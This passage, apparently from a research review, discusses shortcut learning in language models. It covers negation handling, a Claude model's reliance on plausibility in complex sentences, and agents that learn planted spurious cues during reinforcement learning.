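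*How Language Models Process Negation* found that open models often completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", although the negation did make that answer less likely. These models give negation too little weight, which is almost the reverse of the MNLI shortcut, where a trained classifier gives the word "not" too much. Disabling some attention modules largely restored the expected preference. The paper traces the bias in these modules to pretraining, so removing artefacts from a small fine-tuning dataset would not prevent it.

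Models can also rely on which event sounds likely rather than on who did what to whom. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests this with plausible and implausible sentences of increasing complexity. At the second level of complexity, a Claude model answering without step-by-step reasoning got 88.4% of the easy questions right for plausible sentences and 81.8% for implausible ones. On the hard questions it did slightly better with implausible sentences, so plausibility doesn't explain all of its errors.

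At the sixth level, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on hard questions from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions, accuracy rose by 48.9 points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones, which suggests that reasoning made Claude less dependent on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek improved more on plausible sentences, so the effect varies between models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

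New shortcuts can also form during training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted cues in the training questions of agents that could search the web or run code. One cue, a made-up web index number, accompanied factual questions. Adding it to mathematics questions after training raised the agent's rate of unnecessary searches, by 39.2 points on GSM8K. Another cue, which accompanied mathematics questions, had almost no effect on the agent's use of code for factual questions.

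The agent had steadily improved on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward, so a cue may have little influence if the agent rarely succeeds where the cue appears. In the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, by contrast, models relied most on the remaining shortcut when the task was too hard. The shortcut gave the correct label in training, so a model could succeed without learning the task.

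None of these experiments tests whether the newest models use word overlap or negation words the way MNLI classifiers do. The closest evidence is that small LLaMA and Qwen models scored below 50% on HANS's non-entailment pairs after fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI.

Stronger models also make the corruptions less suitable as biased views. The five language models studied in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), with 1 to 32 billion parameters, could often answer correctly after words had been deleted, replaced or misspelled. Smaller transformers trained only on clean sequences also learned to do this. Early layers began the repair at the damaged positions, and later layers carried its effects to the answer. The planted-shortcut test would therefore have to use the model that will read the corrupted text.
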